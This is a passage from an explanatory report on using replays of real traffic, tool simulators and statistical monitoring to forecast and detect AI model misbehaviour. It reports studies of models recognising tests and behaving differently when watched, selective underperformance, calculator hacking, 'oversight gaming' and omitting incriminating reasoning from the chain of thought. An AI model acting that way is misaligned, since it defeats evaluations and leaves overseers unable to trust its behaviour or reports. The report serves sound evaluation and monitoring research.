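The 26.8 per cent figure for scheming mostly reflects one of the 15 tests in that group, which supplied more than half of the transcripts and nearly all of the mentions. In eight of the other tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned being tested, although the detector classified almost every transcript as a test. The absence of such mentions is therefore poor evidence that a model can't detect a test.

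Replays scored slightly below real traffic on all three measures. With more than 200,000 transcripts in each sample, even these small differences are larger than chance would normally produce. They aren't worrying, because the replays looked less like tests than real use did, but they do count against the stronger claim in OpenAI's announcement of the study that models "don't seem to be able to distinguish" replays from real traffic. The detector judged whether each transcript looked like a test, not whether it was a replay. Two transcripts can both look like ordinary use and still differ in ways that a direct comparison would reveal.

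### From low awareness to ordinary behaviour

The results are reassuring if two inferences hold. The first is that GPT-5.2 seldom notices a replay while replying, given that it seldom identifies a replay as a test when asked. The second is that a model that hasn't noticed a test behaves as it would in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives a good argument for the inference about noticing. It treats a model's performance when asked as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly and that the question brings out its full ability. The paper scores ability as the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing. Using the same questions for every model understated some scores by up to 0.08.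 It was sensible to use GPT-5.2 as its own detector, because the aim is to learn what GPT-5.2 can notice. But the experiment showed only that the detector could spot obvious signs, so the detector may have missed subtle ones that it would have caught with a different question.

When a model suspects it is being tested, only the extra suspicion that the replay itself creates can distort the forecast. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool. If a homework question makes a model suspect a test, it will do so in real use too, and a replay that includes the question will reproduce the effect. This is an advantage of replay over invented scenarios, because the tasks come from actual users.

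An average over all conversations can hide that extra suspicion in the ones where the model could do harm. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages give a model an opportunity to do harm, and the model takes it unless it suspects a test. In real use it suspects a test in 20 of those cases and does harm in the other 80. In the replay, an out-of-date web page or a missing file makes it suspicious in 80 cases, so it does harm in only 20, and the forecast is a quarter of what it should be. Yet the share of all messages that arouse suspicion has risen by only 60 in 100,000, or 0.06 percentage points. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, a gap of 0.26 points between real traffic and replays counted as a close match. A more useful check would measure suspicion separately for the requests most likely to lead to misbehaviour.

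OpenAI's own forecasts contain a clear counterexample to the inference about behaviour. GPT-5.4's chain of thought stated that it was in an evaluation about as often in simulation as in real use, but the model still behaved differently. For such statements, one of the 20 categories forecast, the simulation predicted 2.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 2.2. The same simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, mostly because the test environment differed from the product.

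Researchers also disagree on how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In some experiments, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness changed how safely it behaved, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Another study inserted statements of awareness into models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects.

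Awareness of being tested can also make results misleading without making the model better behaved. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models about an evaluation shifted three kinds of behaviour in what looked like a safer direction. The models moved away from distorting information and carrying out risky plans, which is welcome if the change lasts. They also moved slightly towards selective underperformance, doing worse than they could, which might lead a developer testing for dangerous abilities to underestimate those abilities.

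Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deception and found low rates. Apollo could not rule out that the rates were low partly because the model was aware of being tested.

### Replies that another model wrote

The GPT-5.2 experiment was an easy case in one respect, because all the earlier replies in each conversation were GPT-5.2's own. In a forecast for a new model, the earlier replies come from its predecessor, and the new model might detect that they are not its own.

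In one experiment from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 2,772 items built from existing conversations. They replaced an assistant reply in some items with one from another source, then asked 14 models whether a reply had been replaced. Several did well above chance, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

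The ability also depended heavily on the type of session. Claude Opus 4.5 could distinguish its own coding sessions from other models' but was close to guessing on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. This is a reason to repeat OpenAI's chat experiment with histories from a different model.

Some of the clues were unrelated to writing style. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags. A company running a replay should inspect the exact text that reaches the model, including parts that don't appear on screen.

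Earlier replies can affect a candidate's behaviour even if it doesn't identify them as foreign. Wang and colleagues gave models invented earlier answers to harmless questions, such as whether they preferred independent or big-budget video games. In 28 per cent of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the invented answer but still accepted it as its own when asked. The model may just be returning to a stable preference, without any hidden awareness that the answer was foreign. Either way, the effect on a forecast is similar, because the candidate is reacting to a history it might not have produced.

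The model that produced a conversation still influences how realistic a replay seems, even when more of the conversation is replaced. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of conversations produced by six models, then measured how test-like the results seemed. The original model still explained between 8 and 11 per cent of the variation in scores, with no steady decline as more messages were rewritten. Transcripts from Claude models generally seemed more like real use, whichever model was judging. The researchers recommend comparing a model with real conversations from its own family where possible. OpenAI's replays meet this recommendation, since all the models were from the GPT-5 series. An outside auditor who tests one company's model on another company's chats can't assume that the results will be as good.

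### Newer models notice more and may say less

Newer models are generally better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, and their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts on an earlier benchmark in 2025, but the two sets of transcripts are too different for a direct comparison.

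*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that, among fairly small models, larger ones rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context to recognize a test. Replay has an advantage on format because real users' messages rarely look like exam questions. If the same trend holds for the most advanced models, replay could lose part of that advantage, since it may still contain contextual clues, such as a date that conflicts with the search results.

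It is also getting harder to find out whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.5 after each interaction whether it had been in a test, the model recognised 12.5 per cent of the tests. Its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5 per cent. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent between the two models, according to Donnelly and colleagues, so someone reading only the chain of thought would have concluded that awareness was declining.

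Researchers have tried to read awareness from a model's internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined represented tests and real use differently inside, although more than 93.9 per cent of outputs contained no sign of awareness. But a detectable difference between two sets of prompts does not show that the model has recognised any particular prompt as a test. To check whether internal activity reveals such recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried for reading internal activity reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. This was meant to be an easy case, because the model relied on obvious clues.

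OpenAI had the same difficulty with o3. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples late in one stage of training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

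A result from an older model can quickly become outdated. GPT-6 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness in replays than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo ran its own tests, which were not replays, and found such signs in 41.1 per cent of samples when Astra was set to reason at length, according to Forkast, a trade publication. Apollo concluded that low misbehaviour rates in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Astra's awareness may also be higher than its chain of thought suggests, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information.

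OpenAI now looks separately for "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. This category is more useful for forecasting than awareness alone because it concerns what the model does. OpenAI still has to rely on the chain of thought to detect it, so it could miss a model that leaves out the reasoning. The low awareness of GPT-5.2 in replays can't be assumed to hold for other models, and a company would need to repeat the measurement for each candidate.

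### Why agents are harder to replay

A company can replay a chat that involves no tools with little more than the text and the system prompt. An agent also depends on things outside the conversation, because it reads and changes files, sends requests over networks and uses people's accounts. For example, an engineer might ask a deployed agent to fix a program, and the agent might open one file and correct it. If the candidate model asks for a different file during the replay, the recording won't contain that file's contents, and the file may have changed since the original session.

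If the company connects the candidate to the live systems, the candidate might delete data or send confidential information to a stranger, which are the harms the replay is supposed to predict. Reconstructing every file, account and outside service as it was at the time of the original use would avoid this danger but is usually impractical. The remaining option is a tool simulator, which invents the tools' replies. It changes nothing real, but each invented reply could introduce an error.

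Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found independent evidence that simulated coding sessions can look realistic. They built a simulated version of Claude Code by studying the real product's requests, then ran it on ordinary tasks that the institute's staff had given the assistant. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than guessing, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

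The models more easily recognised scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. In their explanations, they often mentioned that the tasks were unusually sensitive, so a more realistic simulator would not have solved the problem. A replay's tasks, by contrast, are as ordinary as the recorded traffic, so it may contain few or none of these high-stakes situations.

### Four aids for the tool simulator

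Williams and colleagues tested tool simulation on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex. They drew the sessions at random from those for which they had a full record of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- **The original transcript.** If the candidate makes the same tool call as the deployed agent, the simulator can return the recorded reply. If the call is similar, it can adapt that reply. The transcript also lets it reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection, which matter because agents often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails.
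- **The code as it stood.** The simulator receives a copy of the project from the time of the session, including files that had not yet been saved to the project's official record. It can run many of the candidate's commands on this copy and return the real results, as long as they need no network or other outside system.
- **A store of past tool replies.** For an unfamiliar call, the simulator can look up how the same tool responded in other sessions. This helps it produce the right format and amount of detail.
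- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up information from online services but can't change anything there. If the candidate asks for a web page, the simulator can fetch it and pass on the contents.

In the example of the engineer's program, the copy of the code would solve the problem, because the simulator could open the file that the candidate asked for. The original transcript becomes less useful as the candidate departs from what the deployed agent did, just as replayed chats diverge from the originals. Read-only access can't show what would have happened if the candidate had changed something, such as an entry in a shared calendar, so the simulator still has to invent that reply. Actions that change something are often the ones that could do the most harm.

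To test realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time without the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each aid improved realism on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

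### What parity with one judge leaves open

The large improvement shows that much of the earlier unrealism came from a lack of information. Parity is harder to interpret because the researchers developed the simulator against this same judge. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately rewrote the simulator's instructions to fool the judge and the judge's instructions to catch the simulator. Strengthening the judge made the test fairer, but the simulator may still avoid only the mistakes that this judge notices. The simulator and judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may also have had the same blind spots. Testing the simulator against an unfamiliar judge from another company would provide better evidence.

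The two continuations used different models as well as different tools. GPT-5.4 wrote the real one and GPT-5.5 the simulated one, so the judge may have responded partly to differences between the models. If it tended to take GPT-5.5's style as a sign that a continuation was real, it could have missed flaws in the simulated tool replies.

The average could also hide a group of sessions that the simulator handles badly. Suppose the judge identified every simulation in the 10 per cent of sessions that involved outside accounts, and chose the simulated version 55 per cent of the time in the rest. The overall figure would be 0.9 × 55, or 49.5 per cent. The published results can't rule this out, and a faulty agent might be able to do the most damage in sessions that involve outside accounts.

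A candidate can also investigate as it works, whereas the judge only reads a finished transcript. The candidate might save a file and reopen it, or compare the clock with the date of the latest code change, and an inconsistency might reveal the simulation. Williams and colleagues planned to measure how often a model classed the simulated sessions as tests, as they had for chats, but their paper gives no figure for these sessions.

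Most importantly, a simulated reply can look real but be wrong. If the candidate runs a set of checks on its code, "all checks passed" and "two checks failed" are equally plausible replies, but only the second gives the candidate a problem it could hide from the engineer. A simulator that reported too few failures could therefore satisfy the judge and still make the candidate look more honest than it is.

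Comparing misbehaviour rates avoids some of these problems, because the forecast is meant to predict those rates. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and compared the results with the model's real behaviour. The rates agreed "just about" within the margin of error, according to OpenAI's announcement. This is better evidence of realism than the judge's score, although the agreement was borderline. It is also the most favourable case for the simulator, since a model that repeats its own work is likely to make many of the tool calls already in the recording. A new model will make more calls whose results aren't in the recording.

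## Rare failures, grader errors and repeated checks

Even a replay that matched real use perfectly would cover a limited number of conversations, and the grader would mislabel some of them. Both problems matter most for rare failures, which include some of the worst. A measurement repeated every week will also look bad some weeks by chance.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the chatbot company grades 1,000 answers about medicines and finds no dangerous advice. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper bound:

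(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean answers, the company can therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 clean answers.

Published safety results often leave this step out. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study that tested a version of OpenAI's o4-mini for misgrading and found none in 2,800 runs. By the rule above, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 930. They write that "zero is not a rate", and also cite the GPT-6 Astra system card, which gives a rate of 0.0 per cent for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer.

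The rule assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand answers from 50 users provide less evidence than a thousand answers from a thousand different users, because faults can cluster, as Anthropic's misrouted requests did.

The same formula gives the chance that a failure of known frequency will appear in a sample. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a simulation of one million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the company would have to simulate 30 million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures on the day of release, though the simulation of one million would probably have shown none.

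### The detection limit in OpenAI's audit

An audit may need more than one example to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues registered their prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a set frequency, they assumed the audit would need at least ten examples. They then calculated how common a behaviour must be to appear ten times in their sample of about 700,000 real conversations.

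They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5 per cent chance that any sufficiently common one would fall short of ten occurrences. The chance that at least one of ten things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so each kind could have a 0.5 per cent chance of falling short. If a behaviour has rate *p*, the expected number of occurrences is *λ* = 700,000 × *p*. For rare events, the chance of nine or fewer is very close to the left side of this equation:

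e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2! + … + *λ*⁹/9!) = 0.005.

The solution is *λ* ≈ 20, so the detection limit is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The researchers can be nearly sure of getting ten examples only if a behaviour is common enough to occur 20 times on average. If it were half as common, they would get fewer than ten about 46 per cent of the time. In a service that produces a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below the limit would occur almost 29,000 times a day.

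The calculation assumes, as the researchers state, that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times. This is a strong assumption, because ten occurrences in 700,000 conversations is one in 70,000, and the audit has to notice both that these scattered replies are odd and that they belong together. If it managed this only 80 per cent of the time, it would miss a new kind at least 20 per cent of the time, however large the sample, and the 5 per cent figure would be wrong. The assumed number of new kinds matters far less, since allowing for 100 of them would raise the limit only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

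There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. Calculator hacking, the only new behaviour it is known to be able to find, was far more common than a fault at the limit. A company could test the audit's sensitivity by planting ten examples of an invented fault among its recorded conversations and checking whether the audit reports it. Until someone does that, the clean audit of GPT-5.4 is good evidence against common new faults but weaker evidence against faults near the limit.

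### Sampling where failures are likely

A company can learn more from the same number of graded answers by choosing more of them from areas where it expects problems. Williams and colleagues propose this method, called stratified sampling, for future simulations. The company then has to correct for the uneven selection.

Suppose a million answers contain 100 faults. A cheap filter marks 10,000 answers as risky, and these contain 90 of the faults, while the other 990,000 contain 10. A uniform sample of 10,000 answers would include about one fault. If the company instead grades 5,000 answers from each group, it will find about 45 faults among the risky ones. It graded half of the risky answers, so it multiplies 45 by two and estimates 90 faults, close to the true total of 100.

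The remaining ten faults are harder to estimate. Each graded answer in the ordinary group represents 198 answers. In about 95 per cent of samples, the company will find no faults in that group and estimate a total of about 90. In most of the other samples it will find one, and the estimate will be about 288. The method is right on average but unreliable for faults that the filter doesn't recognise as risky.

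Pinterest has used a version of this method every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, then divides each post's contribution to the estimate by its probability of selection. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained between 6 and 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone.

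Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample on the posts that looked most dangerous. The margin of error became 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few posts that were unlikely to be selected carried very large weights. Making the score less accurate also widened the margin, by up to 63 per cent, but introduced almost no bias. A company can therefore use a mediocre risk score without getting systematically wrong rates, as long as every answer has some chance of selection.

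### Making failures common, then correcting

When a model rarely fails even on risky prompts, researchers can sample from an altered version that fails more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make it more likely to give harmful answers. They correct for this with importance weighting. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The weights vary too much in long conversations, so the researchers can have the altered model write only the opening and the original write the rest.

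This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The experiments also show that a single answer can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6 per cent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

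A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts, though. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was below one in a million with the original wording but 19 per cent with the worst rewording. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

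Reichherzer and colleagues use a different alteration, which requires the model as it was before and after safety training. They take the change that training made to the probability of each token and push the model in the opposite direction until the failure is common. In their main example, a model should compare two secret codes without revealing anything through the time the comparison takes. The trained model almost never writes the unsafe version, but 124 of 1,024 outputs from the altered model were unsafe. From these they estimate both the failure rate and how fast it changes with the size of the alteration, then extend the line back to the trained model:

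ln(rate in trained model) ≈ ln(rate in altered model) − slope × distance.

Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method estimated rates of around 1 in 100,000, which direct counting might need hundreds of thousands of outputs to measure. But the straight line is an empirical pattern that is not guaranteed to hold over the whole distance, and the tests of it near 1 in 100,000 used versions of one fairly small model.

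### Extrapolating to more prompts

These two methods estimate how often a model fails on prompts the researchers already have. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts, for a much larger set of prompts, how likely the worst prompt is to produce a given behaviour. It estimates the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest values. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln *p* for the worst prompt by the same proportion.

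For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 1,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 100. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a fall of a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will reach 3.1 at 10,000 prompts, so the worst of those should succeed about 5 per cent of the time. In a large deployment with 100,000 prompts, the worst should succeed about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent in the test of 100.

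Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but not to certify that a rate is acceptable. In their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the actual value 34 per cent of the time. It also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts. Replaying recent conversations comes closer to meeting that assumption than using invented attacks.

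Outsiders without access to a model's parameters have fewer options. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) broke a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the chance of a very long answer is one in 100. They searched near the prompts that had produced the longest answers so far, and estimated the chance of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with only 200 queries. However, they generated the prompts from random numbers, and warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

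Stratified sampling fits deployment simulation best of these methods because it starts from real user prompts. But Williams and colleagues note that even a well-corrected sample of old prompts may miss failures that depend on a new tool.

### How grader errors hide a doubling

All the estimates so far assume that the grader's labels are correct. When a fault is rare, even a very accurate grader can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 answers are faulty, and the grader catches 90 per cent of the faulty answers (its sensitivity) but also wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 good ones. The table shows what the grader would report at this fault rate and at twice this rate.

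| Per 100,000 answers | True faults | Faults caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| After the true rate doubles | 20 | 18 | 50 | 68 |

The reported rate is at first about six times the true rate, and it rises by only 15 per cent when the true rate doubles. An increase in false alarms from 50 to 59 would have produced the same rise with no change in the chatbot.

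If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards. Let *s* be the sensitivity, *f* the share of good answers wrongly flagged and *q* the reported rate. Then

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. With the figures above, it gives (0.00059 − 0.0005)/(0.9 − 0.0005), or 10 per 100,000.

The company has to learn *s* and *f* from answers that people have labelled. If pharmacists check 1,000 answers at random, they can expect to see only half a false alarm on average, which is too few to estimate *f*. Checking the answers the grader flagged is much more efficient. A million answers include about 590 of these. If pharmacists check 200 of them at random and find 30 real faults, then about 15 per cent of the 59 flagged answers per 100,000 are real faults, or 8.9 per 100,000. Dividing by the sensitivity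 of 0.9 gives an estimated true rate of 9.8 per 100,000, with a margin of error from about 6.6 to 13.

After the true rate doubles, the same check would find about 53 real faults in 200, which gives an estimate of 20 and a range of about 15 to 25. Two hundred human labels each time are therefore enough to show clearly a doubling that was barely visible in the grader's own figures.

This check can't show how many faults the grader misses. At a true rate of 10 per 100,000 and 90 per cent sensitivity, only one unflagged answer in 100,000 contains a fault, so people would have to read an impractical number to find a few. Companies usually estimate sensitivity from faulty answers they already have, which may be easier to spot than those nobody has found. The error can be large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of known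 defect patterns. It reported no defects in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover a true rate from a grader that flags nothing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when a grader barely distinguishes good answers from bad, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

OpenAI reported that its grader flagged unsafe replies about self-harm in fewer than 4 of every 100,000 of GPT-5.4's real turns, so false alarms in that category can't have been more common than that. We can't tell from the published figures how many such replies the grader missed. Williams and colleagues say their rates come from fixed graders that they had validated but that may be imperfect.

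The same errors can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. OpenAI used one grader for both forecast and outcome, and false alarms added to both figures bring their ratio closer to 1. In the example above, a forecast of 10 and an outcome of 20 would appear as 59 and 68, so a 2× error would look like a 1.15× error. The published numbers do not rule out this effect for the common categories, such as fabricated facts.

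### Fifty-two weekly tests

A company that measures continuously also has to decide, each time, whether the latest figure is unusual. A common convention is to raise an alarm if the figure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. Applied once, this gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Applied in 52 independent weekly tests, it gives

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93,

or a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the company tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, as OpenAI did, it can expect about 52 false alarms a year, one for every week. Engineers who receive that many will soon stop investigating them.

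Dividing the 5 per cent among the 52 tests solves this, but makes a real rise in faults harder to detect. Suppose the company grades 1,000 answers a week and normally finds 20 faults. The ordinary rule raises an alarm at about 28 faults, and the stricter one at about 36. If the fault rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the chance of an alarm in a given week is about two in three under the ordinary rule and one in six under the stricter one. The company also has to choose the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a system that it plans to monitor for as long as people use it.

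Another family of methods lets the company check the results as often as it likes. These methods can be thought of as betting an imaginary $1 that something has gone wrong. To test whether the fault rate has risen from 2 to 6 per cent, the company triples the money whenever an answer is faulty and multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, whenever an answer is fine. If the rate is still 2 per cent, the bet is fair, because the money is multiplied on average by 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 1. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every answer and raise an alarm at $20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent however long it continues.

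If the true fault rate is 6 per cent from the start, the money reaches $20 after about 110 answers on average. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2 to 3 per cent, takes about 1,350 answers with a bet designed for that rise. A rise that comes after a long healthy period can take longer still to detect, because the company must first win back the money it lost on the bet during that period.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used two sets of graded text to compare a method of this kind with the usual practice of repeating a test at the 5 per cent significance level on the most recent data. When nothing had changed, the repeated test raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs on one set and 67 per cent on the other, compared with about 3 per cent for the betting method.

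### The delay before a valid alarm

Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines this kind of guarantee with the correction for grader error. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a model label many answers and people label a few. In its simplest form, the estimated fault rate at each step is

(average model label on the large sample) + (average of human label minus model label on the small sample).

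The second term removes the model's bias, even if the model is a poor grader. The monitor then calculates a lower bound on the average fault rate since release, which remains valid each time it is checked. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The monitor builds on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which argues that an alarm should ignore harmless changes in users' inputs.

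In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 model labels at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200. The average fault rate passed the permitted level at step 280, but the alarm did not come until around step 500. With only the human labels, it came at around step 530. When a better grader, GPT-4.1, provided the labels, the alarm came at about step 450.

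Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since release, which dilutes a recent deterioration with earlier good results. This makes the method better suited to detecting lasting decline than a sudden failure that could cause immediate harm. The experiments also used a lenient default setting, which allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm over the life of the monitor; a stricter setting would take longer to detect a decline. Wrong answers to exam questions are common, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, which a small random sample of human-labelled answers would almost never include.

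Monitoring each topic separately can reveal problems that an overall average hides. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell slightly in a single topic. Monitors for separate topics detected the drop, but a monitor of the overall average never did, whatever share of answers received the more expensive grading. Each added monitor is another chance for a false alarm, though, so the company has to require stronger evidence from each one.

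### Telling drift from noise

Even a change too large to be chance may not come from the model. Williams and colleagues compared the week-to-week variation in misbehaviour rates within a deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. At the median across categories, the variation within a deployment was greater. Among the largest quarter of variations, the change between deployments was greater, so the biggest changes tended to come with a new model. They excluded GPT-5.4 because they had only two weeks of data for it.

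The comparison has several confounders. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so the system being measured changed slightly over time. Users' requests may also have changed with the season, since the GPT-5.2 data ran from 11 December to 31 January.

Chance probably contributed too. If the weekly figures for GPT-5.2 came from the study's sample of about 200,000 conversations, each week had around 27,000. A fault with a constant rate of 5 per 100,000 would then appear 1.35 times a week on average. About a quarter of weeks would show none and about one in six would show three or more, so weekly swings of that size in the rarest categories are not evidence of drift.

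The finding is still a reason not to compare a new model's first week with the old model's last week and attribute the whole difference to the new model. Dobi and colleagues report something similar at Pinterest. In many policy areas, changes in what people posted and in how the grader interpreted borderline cases moved daily figures more than sampling error did. Grading more posts does not remove either effect.

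When the live rate rises, a company can separate the possible causes by having the current grader relabel a stored set of old answers and having the current system answer a stored set of old prompts again. The table shows the pattern the company would expect from each cause.

| What changed | Old answers, graded again | Old prompts, answered again |
|---|---|---|
| The grader became stricter | Rate rises | Rate rises |
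| The system became worse | No change | Rate rises |
| Users began asking for different things | No change | No change |
| Nothing (chance) | No change | No change |

More data will usually distinguish the last two rows, since a chance rise disappears and a change in users' requests may last.

Li tested the regrading of old answers, using 200 that people had already labelled. After every five new items, the current grader labelled one of the old answers again. When Li replaced the grader with a newer version, as a supplier might do without notice, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one set of texts and in 50 of 60 on the other. Detection took about 500 new items. When Li instead told the grader to be stricter, the product appeared to get worse, and the method correctly attributed this to the grader in at least 110 of 120 runs on each set.

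Those results depended on checking the grader often enough. In a test with an artificial shift in the grader's scores, Li used only 50 old answers and regraded one after every 20 new items. The alarm for the product then usually went off well before the alarm for the grader. On the first set of texts, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. A company acting on such a false alarm might withdraw a chatbot that had nothing wrong with it.

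## How a measurement changes a risk decision

When a reliable alarm shows that a company's chatbot has become worse, the company still has to decide whether to withdraw the latest update, restrict it or leave it running while engineers investigate. If the company sets its rule for this decision only after seeing the result, the launch date and the update's popularity will influence the rule.

### Before the result arrives

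The chatbot company grades 1,000 answers about medicines each week and normally finds about 20 faults. Before it looks at the next sample, it should write down the range it expects. If the fault rate is still 2 per cent, about 19 samples in 20 will contain between 12 and 29 faults. Then a manager who hopes to keep a new update can't claim that 34 faults is normal for a week.

The company also has to decide how many faults trigger action and what that action is, and name a person who may take it without asking the team that built the update. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) points out that the trigger and the authority to act can fail separately. A team may know exactly who is responsible but have alarms that only detect software errors and don't respond to what an agent did, or it may have excellent alarms but nobody with the authority to act on them. The paper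 analyses model teams and did not observe real ones, but both failures are plausible.

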